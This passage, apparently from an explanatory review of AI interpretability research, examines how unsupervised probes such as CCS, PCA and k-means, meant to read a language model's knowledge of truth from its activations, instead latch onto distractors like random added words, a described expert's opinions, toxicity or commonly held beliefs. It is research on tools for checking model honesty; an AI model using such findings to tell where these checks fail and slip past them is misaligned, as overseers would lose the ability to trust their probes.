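The probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but its answers need have nothing to do with truth.

The proof does not show that a linear probe can produce every such pattern or that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method learns in practice. In one experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews for a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS no longer predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. In many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting weights, it predicted the added word perfectly.

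Two simpler methods, PCA and k-means, also found the added word. All three seem to pick out whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. CCS also agreed with PCA more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. The consistency condition may therefore add little beyond what the paired texts already provide.

Opinions are a more realistic distraction than random words. When the prompt described Alice as an expert and gave her view of each review, all three methods predicted her view instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in her opinion, so the result does not prove that the methods had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

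Another experiment avoids this explanation by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. Earlier examples in the prompt showed her sorting texts by topic and always answering wrongly about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though the same probes did well on other topics. PCA and k-means were mostly accurate on both companies and other topics, so the most prominent feature was not always the distracting one.

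Burns has argued that a model has few features as consistent as truth, so people could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because predicting internet text requires a model to represent what many groups believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They expect later methods to avoid distractions such as "Banana" but still confuse the model's knowledge with someone else's beliefs.

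### Later methods and the use of labels

Some later work improves the search but does not solve this problem. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) redefines consistency so that a standard linear calculation can find the directions. This should remove the dependence on random starting weights, but features other than truth can still be consistent. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that whether a truth direction also works for negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. If so, some models may have no single direction for CCS to find.

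*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead describes a method that searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. The method's accuracy was 90.9% on TruthfulQA and 77.0% on mathematics problems, compared with 63.0% and 67.0% for CCS. The comparison gave CCS an advantage, because its figures come from its best layer and the better of its two possible directions. However, the new method also works only when the target concept is salient to the model, and otherwise does no better than chance.

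*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods on data with a prominent feature other than truth, and all became less accurate. In one test, the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit. All but one method produced labels that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better. The methods tested included some that train on labelled easy examples before moving to harder ones, so adding labels does not necessarily fix the problem.

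Labels help most on questions where the candidate features disagree. If a search finds 100 false candidates, and each matches the truth on a random half of the questions, an average of only about 0.1 would still match every label after ten labelled questions. A causal test could eliminate others. If a direction tracks only "Banana" and "Shed", moving the activations along it should not change the model's answers about a review. But a direction that tracks Alice's opinion could pass this test, because her opinion may well influence the model's answers. The shared direction found by Ying and colleagues did not improve the model's choices, so a real truth direction could also fail the test.

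The hardest feature to rule out is one that represents what well-informed people believe. It matches the truth on every question that people can label correctly, so no number of those labels can distinguish it from a feature that represents the truth. The two features differ only where people are mistaken, and there human labels would match the wrong one. To tell them apart, an operator would need evidence that does not depend on human belief, such as an experiment, a formal proof or an event that has since happened.
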